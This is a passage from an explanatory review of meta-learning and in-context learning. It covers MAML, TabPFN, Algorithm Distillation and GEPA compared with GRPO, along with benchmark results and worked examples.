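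The training loss matters as well as the practice on many tasks. In a control experiment, researchers trained the same kind of transformer to reproduce answers already in its context instead of predicting the next one. It did just as well with long contexts, but with short ones it did worse and fitted noisy points with needlessly complicated curves. The other transformer learned to fit the data with simpler explanations because it was trained to predict unseen items.

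The team also tested GPT-4 on Mastermind, with a description of the task. It did far worse than the small transformer, and worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each label from how often it had occurred. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test directly scored the probabilities it gave to the answer, so a current model that reasons in writing might do much better. The result still shows that broad pretraining doesn't guarantee fast learning on every new task. As one remedy, the paper proposes training separate inner learners for particular kinds of data, as others have done for tables with TabPFN.

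*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compared the order in which the two kinds of learner pick up the parts of a problem. An ordinary network learned one linear regression problem by gradient descent, while an LSTM that had trained on many such problems learned it in context. The LSTM needed roughly a thousandth as many examples. It also learned all the components of the problem at about the same time, whereas gradient descent learned the strongest one first and the weak ones much later. Two other tasks gave similar results.

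| Task | Comparison | Extra learning time, gradient descent | Extra learning time, trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A component 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times |
| Sums of five sine waves | Highest frequency against lowest | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Choosing rewarded actions in five situations | Last situation learned against first | about 400 times | 4.3 times |

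Bayesian inference, which Rabinowitz calculated exactly for linear regression and approximately for the sine waves, also picked up all the components at about the same time. This is further evidence that outer training pushes a network towards Bayesian inference. When Rabinowitz trained an LSTM by gradient descent on a single regression problem, it learned the strongest component first, like any other network, so the LSTM's design doesn't explain the difference.

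These failures resemble the fair coin case. When a component was stronger than nearly all those in training, the LSTM learned only part of it. Another LSTM, trained on waves that contained only the three higher frequencies, completely ignored the two lower ones, even when they were clearly present in the data it was later given.

Outer training also took many examples. The LSTM for linear regression trained on 80 million problems with 20 examples each, or 1.6 billion examples. The ordinary network's full training run on one problem took 400,000 examples, so building the inner learner took as many examples as solving about 4,000 problems from scratch. A better optimizer cut that to about 400 problems. Whether the inner learner is more efficient overall depends on how many new problems it solves.

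### How many tasks are enough

An inner learner that knew only the exact tasks from its training would be of little use. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when a transformer can solve new tasks. Each task is a list of eight numbers that determine how strongly an output depends on each of eight inputs. The transformer receives up to 16 noisy examples and predicts the output for a new input. The team varied the number of different tasks in training from very few to about a million, while keeping the total number of training sequences the same.

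Two ideal learners serve as references. One knows exactly which tasks were in the training set and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The other is ridge regression, which suits any task from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. With a single input, ridge regression estimates the slope as

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a noise variance of 0.25, the estimate is $10/5.25\approx1.9$, close to the true slope of 2. A memorizing learner that had seen only slopes of 1 and 5 in training would settle on 1, and further examples would only make it more certain.

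With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing learner, doing as well as possible on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, with a turning point somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that point, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer memorize more. Above it, more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer's turning point was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't move it.

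So the inner learner that did best on new tasks had not minimised its loss on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. The transformer's behaviour was still Bayesian in another sense, because ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for the wider distribution of tasks. Something in the network or its training seems to favour the smoother solution. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered the turning point, which fits this idea.

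The number of training tasks needed roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, while the number needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. This is encouraging for generalization, but the new tasks were linear problems from the same distribution as the training tasks. The experiment doesn't show that a transformer trained this way could learn a different kind of relationship.

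### When training favours context and when it favours weights

Outer training doesn't always produce an inner learner, because a network can also store the answers in its weights. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) gave small transformers tasks solvable either way. In one task, the transformer receives two handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to label another picture of one of them. It can copy the label from the context or memorize the labels of all 1,623 characters.

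Ku and colleagues varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the labels in the context were right. They then tested the transformers with context labels that contradicted the current correct ones, to see whether the answers followed the context or the weights. The transformers used the context when the correct labels changed often and the context was reliable, and generally relied on their weights when the labels stayed the same. A second task, with points on a sine curve, gave the same overall pattern. They compare this to evolution, in which a trait that is useful in every generation can become fixed in the genes, while changing conditions favour animals that adapt during their lives.

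The one exception was when the labels in the context were always right. Transformers then kept using them to classify the characters, even when each character's label never changed. Reading the labels from the context and memorizing them in the weights both give perfect answers in this case, so switching would not improve accuracy.

Transformers also changed methods during training. With stable labels, they first copied from the context and later relied on their weights. With sine curves that changed moderately over time, they relied on their weights first and the context later. Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each method is to learn, measured by the total loss accumulated during training. Attention can easily copy a label, but memorizing the labels of 1,623 characters takes a long time. For sine curves, storing one typical curve is easier than learning to fit a new curve from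 ten points. To test this explanation, Ku and colleagues cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing much easier. The transformer then relied on its weights first and switched to the context later.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. In-context learning emerges when each item is too rare to learn in the weights and the context is useful across a wide variety of data. Longer training on the rare items can then replace it with learning in the weights. The paper also shows that real language models use their context less after being made to memorize more. This may partly explain why Llama-2 gained so little from worked examples after ordinary fine-tuning. Further weight updates can therefore weaken an inner learner after it has formed.

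### Training the starting point of gradient descent

Learning through weight updates can be fast too. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method called MAML that trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough for a new task. An inner loop takes one or more steps on a task's examples, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to lower the loss after those steps:

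$$\theta'_\tau=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_\tau(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_\tau L_\tau(\theta'_\tau)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate, and the loss on the right uses new examples from the same task. The starting weights don't have to perform well on any task before the inner update.

In the coin example, the gradient learner can partly imitate the ideal inner learner if its single weight $z$ is replaced with a product of two weights, $z=v\cdot w$, starting at $w=0$ and $v=5.5$. The first prediction is still 0.5. After one head, the gradient for $w$ is $-0.5\times5.5$, so a step at the same learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to about 0.275. Then $z$ is about 1.5 and the prediction is 0.82. A second head raises it to 0.89. Both predictions match the ideal inner learner's. The large starting value of $v$ makes the prediction very sensitive to changes in $w$, and an outer loop could find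 such a value by training on many coins. After a head and then a tail, however, this learner predicts 0.28, while the ideal learner predicts 0.50.

Finn and colleagues showed the effect on sine curves. A network trained with MAML could fit a new curve from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it got the other half about right, so the starting weights must have contained the general shape of a sine wave. A network pretrained on the same curves in the ordinary way couldn't adapt to so few points.

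On Mini-ImageNet, where a network sorts pictures into five new categories, MAML was 48.7 percent accurate with one example per category. Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning scored 28.9 percent, and guessing would score 20 percent. MAML, which updates its weights for each new task, also beat a network that learned from its running memory on a test with handwritten characters, by 89.7 to 82.8 percent, when neither used layers designed for images. Practice on related tasks can therefore make an inner learner fast whether its weights change or stay fixed.

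Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) then asked how much of this learning happens in the inner loop. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, they kept some or all of the network's layers fixed during the inner steps and measured accuracy on the same kind of picture test.

| Layers that the inner steps change | One example per category | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| All (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
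| All in training, only the last in testing | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the last, in training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Only the last in training, none in testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |

In the bottom row, the team removed the last layer for the test and labelled each new picture by its similarity to the examples. Removing nearly all the inner updates lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. In several simulated control tasks, updating only the last layer also worked at least about as well as updating every layer. The outer loop had already learned which features of a picture matter, so the inner loop mainly had to match those features to the new labels.

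This fits the coin example, in which the prior supplies most of what the learner needs and the new data only select among possibilities. But the test categories came from the same collection of pictures as the training categories, so the old features suited them. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that a later method, BOIL, does better than MAML when the test pictures come from a different dataset. BOIL changes the earlier layers in the inner loop and leaves the last one fixed. Reusing features may therefore be enough only when the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

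### Does a transformer run gradient descent on its context?

MAML's inner loop is gradient descent because its designers wrote it that way. Several researchers have argued that transformers learn to run gradient descent by themselves, in their activations. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, start from a simple piece of algebra. Take a linear model with all its weights at zero, and let it take one gradient step on the squared error over examples $(x_i,y_i)$. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

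$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

This has the same form as attention, with the new input $x$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $\eta y_i$ as a value. It lacks only the softmax, which turns the matches between the query and the keys into shares that add up to one. Linear attention also leaves out the softmax, so one layer of it can carry out one gradient step, and each further layer can carry out another. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a rate of 0.1, one layer gives a slope of 1, two give 1.5 and three give 1.75, approaching the true slope of 2.

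Von Oswald and colleagues also found that training leads to such weights. A single linear layer trained on many regression problems made the same predictions as one gradient step, and its predictions responded in the same way to changes in the inputs. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs described them well. With ordinary softmax attention, the match was only approximate. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out both gradient descent and ridge regression. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) reports that Akyürek and colleagues also found that trained models behave like these algorithms and approach the Bayesian answer on linear problems.

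A transformer that is able to run an algorithm may still never learn to do so. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the best weights for a linear transformer implement preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes for different directions in the data. Training adjusts those step sizes to suit the problems in the training data.

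Identifying an algorithm from its predictions is also hard. On linear problems, ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer, and gradient descent stopped at the right time gives nearly the same one, so a transformer that matches one of the three will roughly match the others. Mainali and Teixeira mention evidence from Fu and colleagues for another candidate, a method similar to Newton's, which uses the curvature of the loss to reach the answer in fewer steps. For transformers that classify inputs, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a version of gradient descent based on similarity between examples.

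The claim is weakest for large language models, which use softmax attention and train on text instead of regression problems. Many prompts also don't require the model to fit anything. If a user lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, the model has already learned in training that it is Berlin, and the examples only show what kind of answer to give. Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT models learn from prompts by gradient descent too, partly by rewriting linear attention so that it looks like a gradient update. But any linear attention layer can be rewritten that way, whatever it computes, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

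The order of the examples is a further problem. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but the language model that Bertsch and colleagues tested became much less accurate when they sorted its examples by category. This rules out the simplest version of the claim, in which each layer takes one step on all the examples at once. A version that takes a step after each example is still possible, because its result would depend on the order.

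If a transformer does run something like gradient descent on the examples in its context, it can learn faster than the gradient descent that trained it, because training also sets the step sizes it uses. Mainali and Teixeira calculated exactly what a single layer of linear attention learns from regression problems. With one input and $N$ examples per problem, their formula gives an average estimate of $N/(N+2)$ times the true slope, or 83 percent with ten examples. The layer gets this close in one step because its weights contain the right step size for the spread of the training inputs. If new inputs are spread twice as widely, the formula gives an estimate 3.3 times the true slope.

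## Trained inner learners measured against standard algorithms

The coin and regression examples show why a trained inner learner can be fast, but not whether it can beat the algorithms people use in practice. Researchers have compared the two on tables of data, curve fitting and tasks that an agent learns by trial and error. Both get the same new data, but only the network was trained beforehand on similar problems, as in Elmoznino and colleagues' tests, so its results include the benefit of that training.

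### Predicting a column of a table

Many practical problems involve predicting one column of a table, such as whether each loan applicant will repay. For about 20 years the best tools for this were gradient-boosted decision trees. They add up the predictions of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The software builds new trees for every table, and users often spend hours trying different settings.

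In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) replaced this procedure with TabPFN, a transformer that takes the whole table as its context. They trained it only on synthetic tables, about 130 million of them, each with up to 2,048 labelled rows. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects and gives each link a random function, such as a small decision tree. It then feeds in random noise, records the values at some points of the network as columns, and picks one column as the target. The program hides the target in some rows, and a gradient step trains the transformer to predict the hidden values.

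After that, the weights stay fixed. For a real table, TabPFN reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing values in a single pass. Its attention compares cells within each row, then within each column. When predicting a row, it uses the labelled rows but not the other rows it has to predict. As in the coin example, training pushes the network towards Bayesian inference, here with the synthetic tables as the prior.

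Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On each dataset, the scores below run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. With default settings, the strongest competitor was CatBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Method | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, up to 4 hours of tuning | 0.822 | 0.875 |
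| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, up to 4 hours of tuning | 0.952 | 0.968 |

With default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers. Scores that stretch the gap between the best and worst method on every dataset can make small differences look large. TabPFN matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the rows, which is a more direct measure of sample efficiency than such scores.

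TabPFN's outer training took about two weeks, or 336 hours, on eight graphics cards. If the model saves four hours of tuning on each new table, the time saved equals the training time after 84 tables. This compares only elapsed time, since the tuning ran on ordinary processors, and it leaves out the experiments that led to the final design. Even so, 84 tables is a low threshold for a model that anyone can download and reuse. However, with 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds.

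Chlon and Huang ran smaller tests with their betting procedure. TabPFN beat boosted trees in every repetition on two tables with 128 labelled rows each. For predicting air pressure on aircraft wing sections, the result depended on the amount of data. A model trained on 128 designs beat an in-context learner every time, but with 32 designs the in-context learner won two of three repetitions.

### How large a table can get before the lead disappears

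Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better on tables with more than 10,000 rows. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2025) reported in *TabPFN-2.5* that a later version of TabPFN, for up to 50,000 rows, still beat tuned trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) raised the limit to a million rows.

The most detailed recent results come from *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), a report by the company that develops the model. It uses TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and rates each method with Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. In this table, each score for the trees and the ordinary neural network comes from a combination of several tuned models.

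| Datasets | TabPFN-3.5 | Best boosted trees | Best ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1866 | 1404 | 1474 |
| 36 with 500 to 10,000 training rows | 1796 | 1372 | 1455 |
| 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows | 2293 | 1600 | 1608 |

Across all the datasets, TabPFN-3.5 leads the best trees by 462 points, or about 14 wins for every loss. It typically took 1.8 seconds per 1,000 rows to fit, while the trees took about 417 seconds.

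TabPFN-3.5's Elo lead is larger on the bigger tables, the reverse of what Hollmann and colleagues had expected. But Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. The report also estimates how much each method would gain by switching to the best method for each dataset. On this measure, TabPFN-3.5 and the best trees differ by about 9 percentage points in both size groups. The Elo lead may be larger on bigger tables because their results are less noisy, so the better method wins more consistently.

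The advantage fades on still larger tables and on some kinds of new data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Some test sets came from a group absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital, and others from a later period. In-context models were competitive or better on most datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but trees and ordinary neural networks did better on larger tables and on new groups.

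Purucker and colleagues ran two of the three in-context models, including TabPFN-2.6, only on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. For larger datasets, they used the score of a random forest, a simpler tree method, with default settings instead. The comparison above 100,000 rows therefore includes only one in-context model, TabICLv2.

TabPFN-3.5 can process a million rows and came first overall on the same benchmark, but tuned neural networks still scored highest on the largest tables and when tested on new groups or later periods. When the largest tables were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods on both new groups and later periods. As of late 2026, the lead probably disappears somewhere above 100,000 rows. The 2025 limit of 10,000 rows was the largest size Hollmann and colleagues had tested, so it doesn't show exactly how far that point has moved.

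There are at least two reasons to expect a crossover. A good prior helps most when data are scarce, so it adds less on a large table. TabPFN also becomes slow, because beyond about 128,000 rows its running time grows with the square of the number of rows.

Developers can sometimes fix a model's weakness by changing the tables it trains on. For TabPFN-3.5, they generated more tables in which the hidden rows came from a different group than the visible ones. Results on new groups improved, but the developers also doubled the model's width and changed how it represents each cell, so the new tables may explain only part of the gain.

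Prior Labs, which sells access to TabPFN, chose which results to present, and some of its researchers also worked on *Beyond IID*. The lead over trees isn't universal, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie on medical data.

### Measured against an optimal learner

Boosted trees are a strong competitor on real tables, but nobody knows the best possible score there. Researchers can calculate that score for synthetic problems, and Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, used this to measure how many more examples an inner learner needs than an optimal learner.

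In each problem, the learner gets noisy points from a curve made by adding sine and cosine waves, and has to predict the curve's height at a new position. The learner isn't given the number of frequencies in the curve, which ranges from 1 to 10. Joo and Klabjan trained transformers on 64 million such problems with up to 50 points each, then tested them with up to 100 points. They did this separately for nine combinations of noise and signal strength.

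The optimal learner fits the points ten times, once for each possible number of frequencies. It then combines the ten predictions by Bayesian inference. The inefficiency of the transformer at a target error $r$ is

$$R(r)=\frac{\text{examples the transformer needs to reach } r}{\text{examples the optimal learner needs to reach } r}$$

If the transformer needs 58 points to reach a target error and the optimal learner needs 40, the ratio is 1.45. Joo and Klabjan chose targets within the range of errors the transformer had reached, and averaged the ratio over the nine combinations.

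| Target | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Easiest 30 percent of the range | at most 1.1 |
| 70 percent of the way to the hardest | about 1.2 |
| Hardest | about 1.45 |

Reaching the 30 percent mark took 19 examples on average. Up to that point, the transformer was nearly optimal and more efficient than three standard statistical methods that choose a single number of frequencies. Those methods did better at the hardest targets. In about a fifth of cases, the transformer missed the target even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

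The loss of efficiency has a simple explanation. The optimal learner's error, beyond the unavoidable noise, keeps falling as it gets more examples. The transformer makes an additional error of its own, because its weights only approximate the optimal calculation. That additional error levels off after a few examples. Suppose the optimal learner's error after $t$ examples is $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the transformer always adds 0.02. To reach a total error of $q$, the optimal learner needs $1/q^2$ examples and the transformer needs $1/(q-0.02)^2$. These numbers are made up, but they show the pattern:

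| Target error | Optimal learner | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 157 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,112 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | never | – |

A constant error that hardly matters at first therefore becomes a serious problem when the user wants high accuracy. Larger transformers and longer practice problems reduced the additional error, but it didn't shrink towards zero as the number of examples grew. It also rose sharply once the context was more than about twice as long as in training.

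Joo and Klabjan's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the additional error never falls below some fixed amount. Their experiments support that assumption for transformers of up to three times the standard size, but they can't rule out that other designs or training would bring the error below that amount.

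The comparison is also demanding, because the optimal learner knew exactly how the curves were generated, which no one knows for a real table. Needing 45 percent more examples is a small disadvantage compared with the thousandfold advantage that Rabinowitz measured over gradient descent from scratch. The result matters most for someone who has plenty of data and needs a very accurate answer.

### Learning to imitate a learning algorithm

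In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and the training program updates the agent's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This usually takes a great many episodes, or complete attempts at the task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to learn from rewards in its context (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022).

The main tests used simple games. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid, where it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. It gets a reward of 1 for each and sees only its own position. An episode lasts 50 steps. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, so the game has 6,561 different tasks.

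Algorithm Distillation has three steps:

1. A standard algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks. The researchers save every position, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last successful ones. This record is a learning history.
2. A transformer trains on stretches of these histories that cover several episodes. At each point it has to predict the agent's next action from everything that came before.
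3. The researchers freeze the transformer's weights and give it a new task with an empty context. Its own actions and rewards fill the context as it plays.

The second step uses the same loss as next-token prediction, with actions in place of tokens. The agent in the history was improving, so its next action comes from a slightly better strategy than those already in the context. To predict that action well, the transformer has to infer the improvement. On a new task, it then improves on its own earlier attempts in the same way.

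Two control experiments support this explanation. A transformer trained only on expert agents' attempts, which show no improvement, failed to learn new tasks in most of the games. A near-optimal learner emerged only when the context was long enough for two to four episodes, because shorter contexts contain too little of the improvement.

The number of training tasks also mattered. Transformers trained on up to 18 versions of Dark Key-to-Door didn't learn new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 versions learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best. Raventós and colleagues found something similar for regression, where a transformer needed enough different tasks before it stopped relying on the ones it was trained on.

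### Where the speed came from

The trained transformer learned new tasks in fewer episodes than the algorithm it imitated, although the algorithm's final scores were slightly higher. Much of the transformer's speed advantage came from how Laskin and colleagues prepared the training histories.

In most of the tests, the standard algorithm ran many copies of the agent at once, 100 in the grid games, and learned from all their experience together. Each saved history covered only one copy, so it left out most of the experience behind that agent's improvement. The transformer learned from these histories to improve at the same rate using only one agent's experience. Laskin and colleagues themselves call the gain a by-product of this arrangement.

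The researchers also ran a test with a single agent per task. The standard algorithm played 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 versions of Dark Key-to-Door. Before training the transformer, they kept only every tenth episode, so an agent that began to find the key reliably around episode 1,000 appeared to do so around episode 100. The transformer trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than the original algorithm.

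A transformer that copied the thinned histories perfectly would learn ten times as fast as its source, so thinning alone could explain a speed-up of up to tenfold. Laskin and colleagues don't report running this test with the full histories, so we don't know how much faster than its source the transformer would have been without thinning.

The gain is still real, because the transformer needs fewer episodes on a new task. Thinning can work only if the original algorithm uses its experience wastefully. An agent that has found the key once could in principle go straight back to it, but an algorithm that changes its weights slightly after each attempt needs many more episodes to do so reliably. But the researchers chose the factor of ten, so outer training didn't discover the faster pace on its own, and the transformer learned it from the data they provided.

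The single-agent test also allows an estimate of the cost. The histories took

$$2{,}048\times2{,}000=4{,}096{,}000$$

episodes to collect. If a new task takes the transformer 200 episodes instead of 2,000, each new task saves 1,800. The outer experience then pays for itself after

$$\frac{4{,}096{,}000}{1{,}800}\approx2{,}300$$

new tasks. The saving of 1,800 episodes is an assumption based on the length of the shortened histories, not a measurement. At half that saving, the break-even point would be about 4,550 tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has only about 4,500 tasks that weren't used in training, so the investment might never pay off within this game. The estimate also counts only experience and leaves out the computation for training the transformer.

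Most of that work went into training thousands of separate agents. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues avoided this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2024). They used a program that was given the goal's location, and made its actions completely random at first, then gradually less random. The resulting record looks like a learning history, although no learning took place. A transformer trained on such records still learned to find new goals by trial and error.

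When the randomness never fell to zero, so that the best player in the data was mediocre, the transformer outperformed that player on new tasks.

| Game | Best player in the data | Transformer on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden square | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key and door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Finding a platform in a 3D arena | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Records of play that goes from worse to better are enough to train the transformer, so it doesn't need a real learning algorithm to imitate. The researchers can set how fast the play improves. The method does need a program that can already do the task fairly well, which is easy to write for a small grid but often isn't available for harder problems.

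### Training for reward, and tasks that break the pattern

An inner learner can also be trained from rewards alone, without histories to imitate. Duan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 as RL². A network with a memory plays several episodes of the same task in a row, keeping its memory between them. Outer training maximizes its total reward across the episodes, so exploring early can raise that total if the network later uses what it found.

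Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with RL², which they trained for a billion steps. Both methods reached the same final performance in the grid games, and Algorithm Distillation came within 13 percent of RL² in the 3D arena.

Algorithm Distillation and RL² differed more on a task that broke the pattern of the training data. The learner had 100 turns to choose among ten options with unknown payoffs. The rewards were under odd-numbered options 95 percent of the time in training, and under even-numbered options at the same rate in the test. Both methods did well on tasks like those in training, but on the reversed tasks only Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated.

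A likely reason is that the standard algorithm starts every task with no preference for odd or even options, and its histories show it testing the options and comparing the results. RL² was trained to maximize reward, which favours a network biased towards odd options. This bias saves time in training but hurts performance when the pattern changes, as the prior over biased coins did with a fair coin. The test covers only one simple kind of task, but it suggests that two inner learners with similar results in training can perform very differently outside training.

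DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, applied the reward-based approach on a much larger scale. The agent, a transformer with a memory, trained on a vast range of tasks in simulated 3D worlds. The tasks were chosen automatically to suit its current ability. With its weights fixed, it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. Those tasks came from the same family of simulated worlds, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would adapt to a different kind of environment.

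## Language-model agents that learn from trial and error in text

Algorithm Distillation and RL² both need a network trained specially to learn from rewards. A language model can learn from trial and error without such training, because it can read a record of its own attempts, identify what went wrong and write advice for next time. The advice goes into its context on later tasks, and its weights stay the same.

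Reinforcement learning can use the same attempts to update the weights. A recorded attempt, called a rollout, contains the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and a score. Running and scoring rollouts is often the main expense, so sample efficiency here usually means how few rollouts a method needs.

### One round of each method

A common way to update the weights is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The training program has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt. An attempt with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

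$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A gradient step makes the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) explains, so a good step in a failed attempt counts against the model as much as the mistake that ruined it.

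When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the advantage as $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a failure, where $q$ is the fraction of the group's attempts that succeed. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, these are 1.73 and −0.58. If all 12 succeed or all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use rollouts to rewrite the model's instructions instead. Their program, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a simple prompt and repeats three steps:

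1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the model with it on three training tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback. It diagnoses the errors and writes a new version of the prompt.
3. The program tries the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a separate set of validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

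GEPA picks the next prompt to revise only from those with the best score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it solves a task that the others fail. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

In one of the test systems, the model answers a question by searching for documents in several stages. The starting prompt for the second search told the model only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's final prompt told it to search for missing information. For example, if the question asks for the population of a whole region and the summary covers one small parish, the model should search for the region.

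This counts as learning from context because the weights never change. But the network is only part of the learner, since a human-written program selects which prompts to test and which to keep.

### GEPA's results against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GRPO made 12 attempts at each of four problems per step for 500 steps, a total of 24,000 rollouts.

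| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Obeying exact rules for the output (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Finding the documents needed to check a claim (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Using an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
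| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA beat GRPO by less than 3 points on that benchmark, and GRPO made the model slightly worse. Over complete runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This comparison understates GEPA's efficiency in one respect, because it includes validation rollouts for GEPA but not for GRPO. On training tasks alone, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts to find its best prompts. Neither of GEPA's counts includes the extra work of reading the attempts and writing new prompts.

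GRPO had a clear lead only on AIME, where it scored 6 points higher. That test has 30 problems, each attempted five times, so 6 points amounts to about two problems.

### What a written diagnosis adds

A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and much less when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each reward carries about 0.08 bits on average. When GRPO uses groups of 12 attempts, about 89 percent of the groups contain no success and therefore provide no learning signal. Written feedback on a failed attempt can still show where it went wrong. Because the model has already been trained on a lot of information about language and the world, it can often use that feedback to turn one failure into a general rule, which takes effect as soon as it is in the prompt.

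In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a path between two points in a network, a puzzle it almost never solved before training. With reinforcement learning alone, its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When the team also evolved the prompt with GEPA, the success rate began to rise around step 50, because the feedback showed where each proposed path had failed. The model solved only a few puzzles with the early prompts, but those successes gave reinforcement learning something to build on.

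However, GEPA and GRPO had the same tasks but not the same information about them, so the comparison isn't fully data-matched. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's written feedback identified the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO got only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends separating how much the feedback reveals from how well a method searches and from what behaviour it can produce at all.

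On PUPA, the feedback only split the score into answer quality and privacy leakage. GEPA still beat GRPO by 5 points, so detailed hints from the evaluator can't explain its whole lead.

### Whether GRPO had enough attempts

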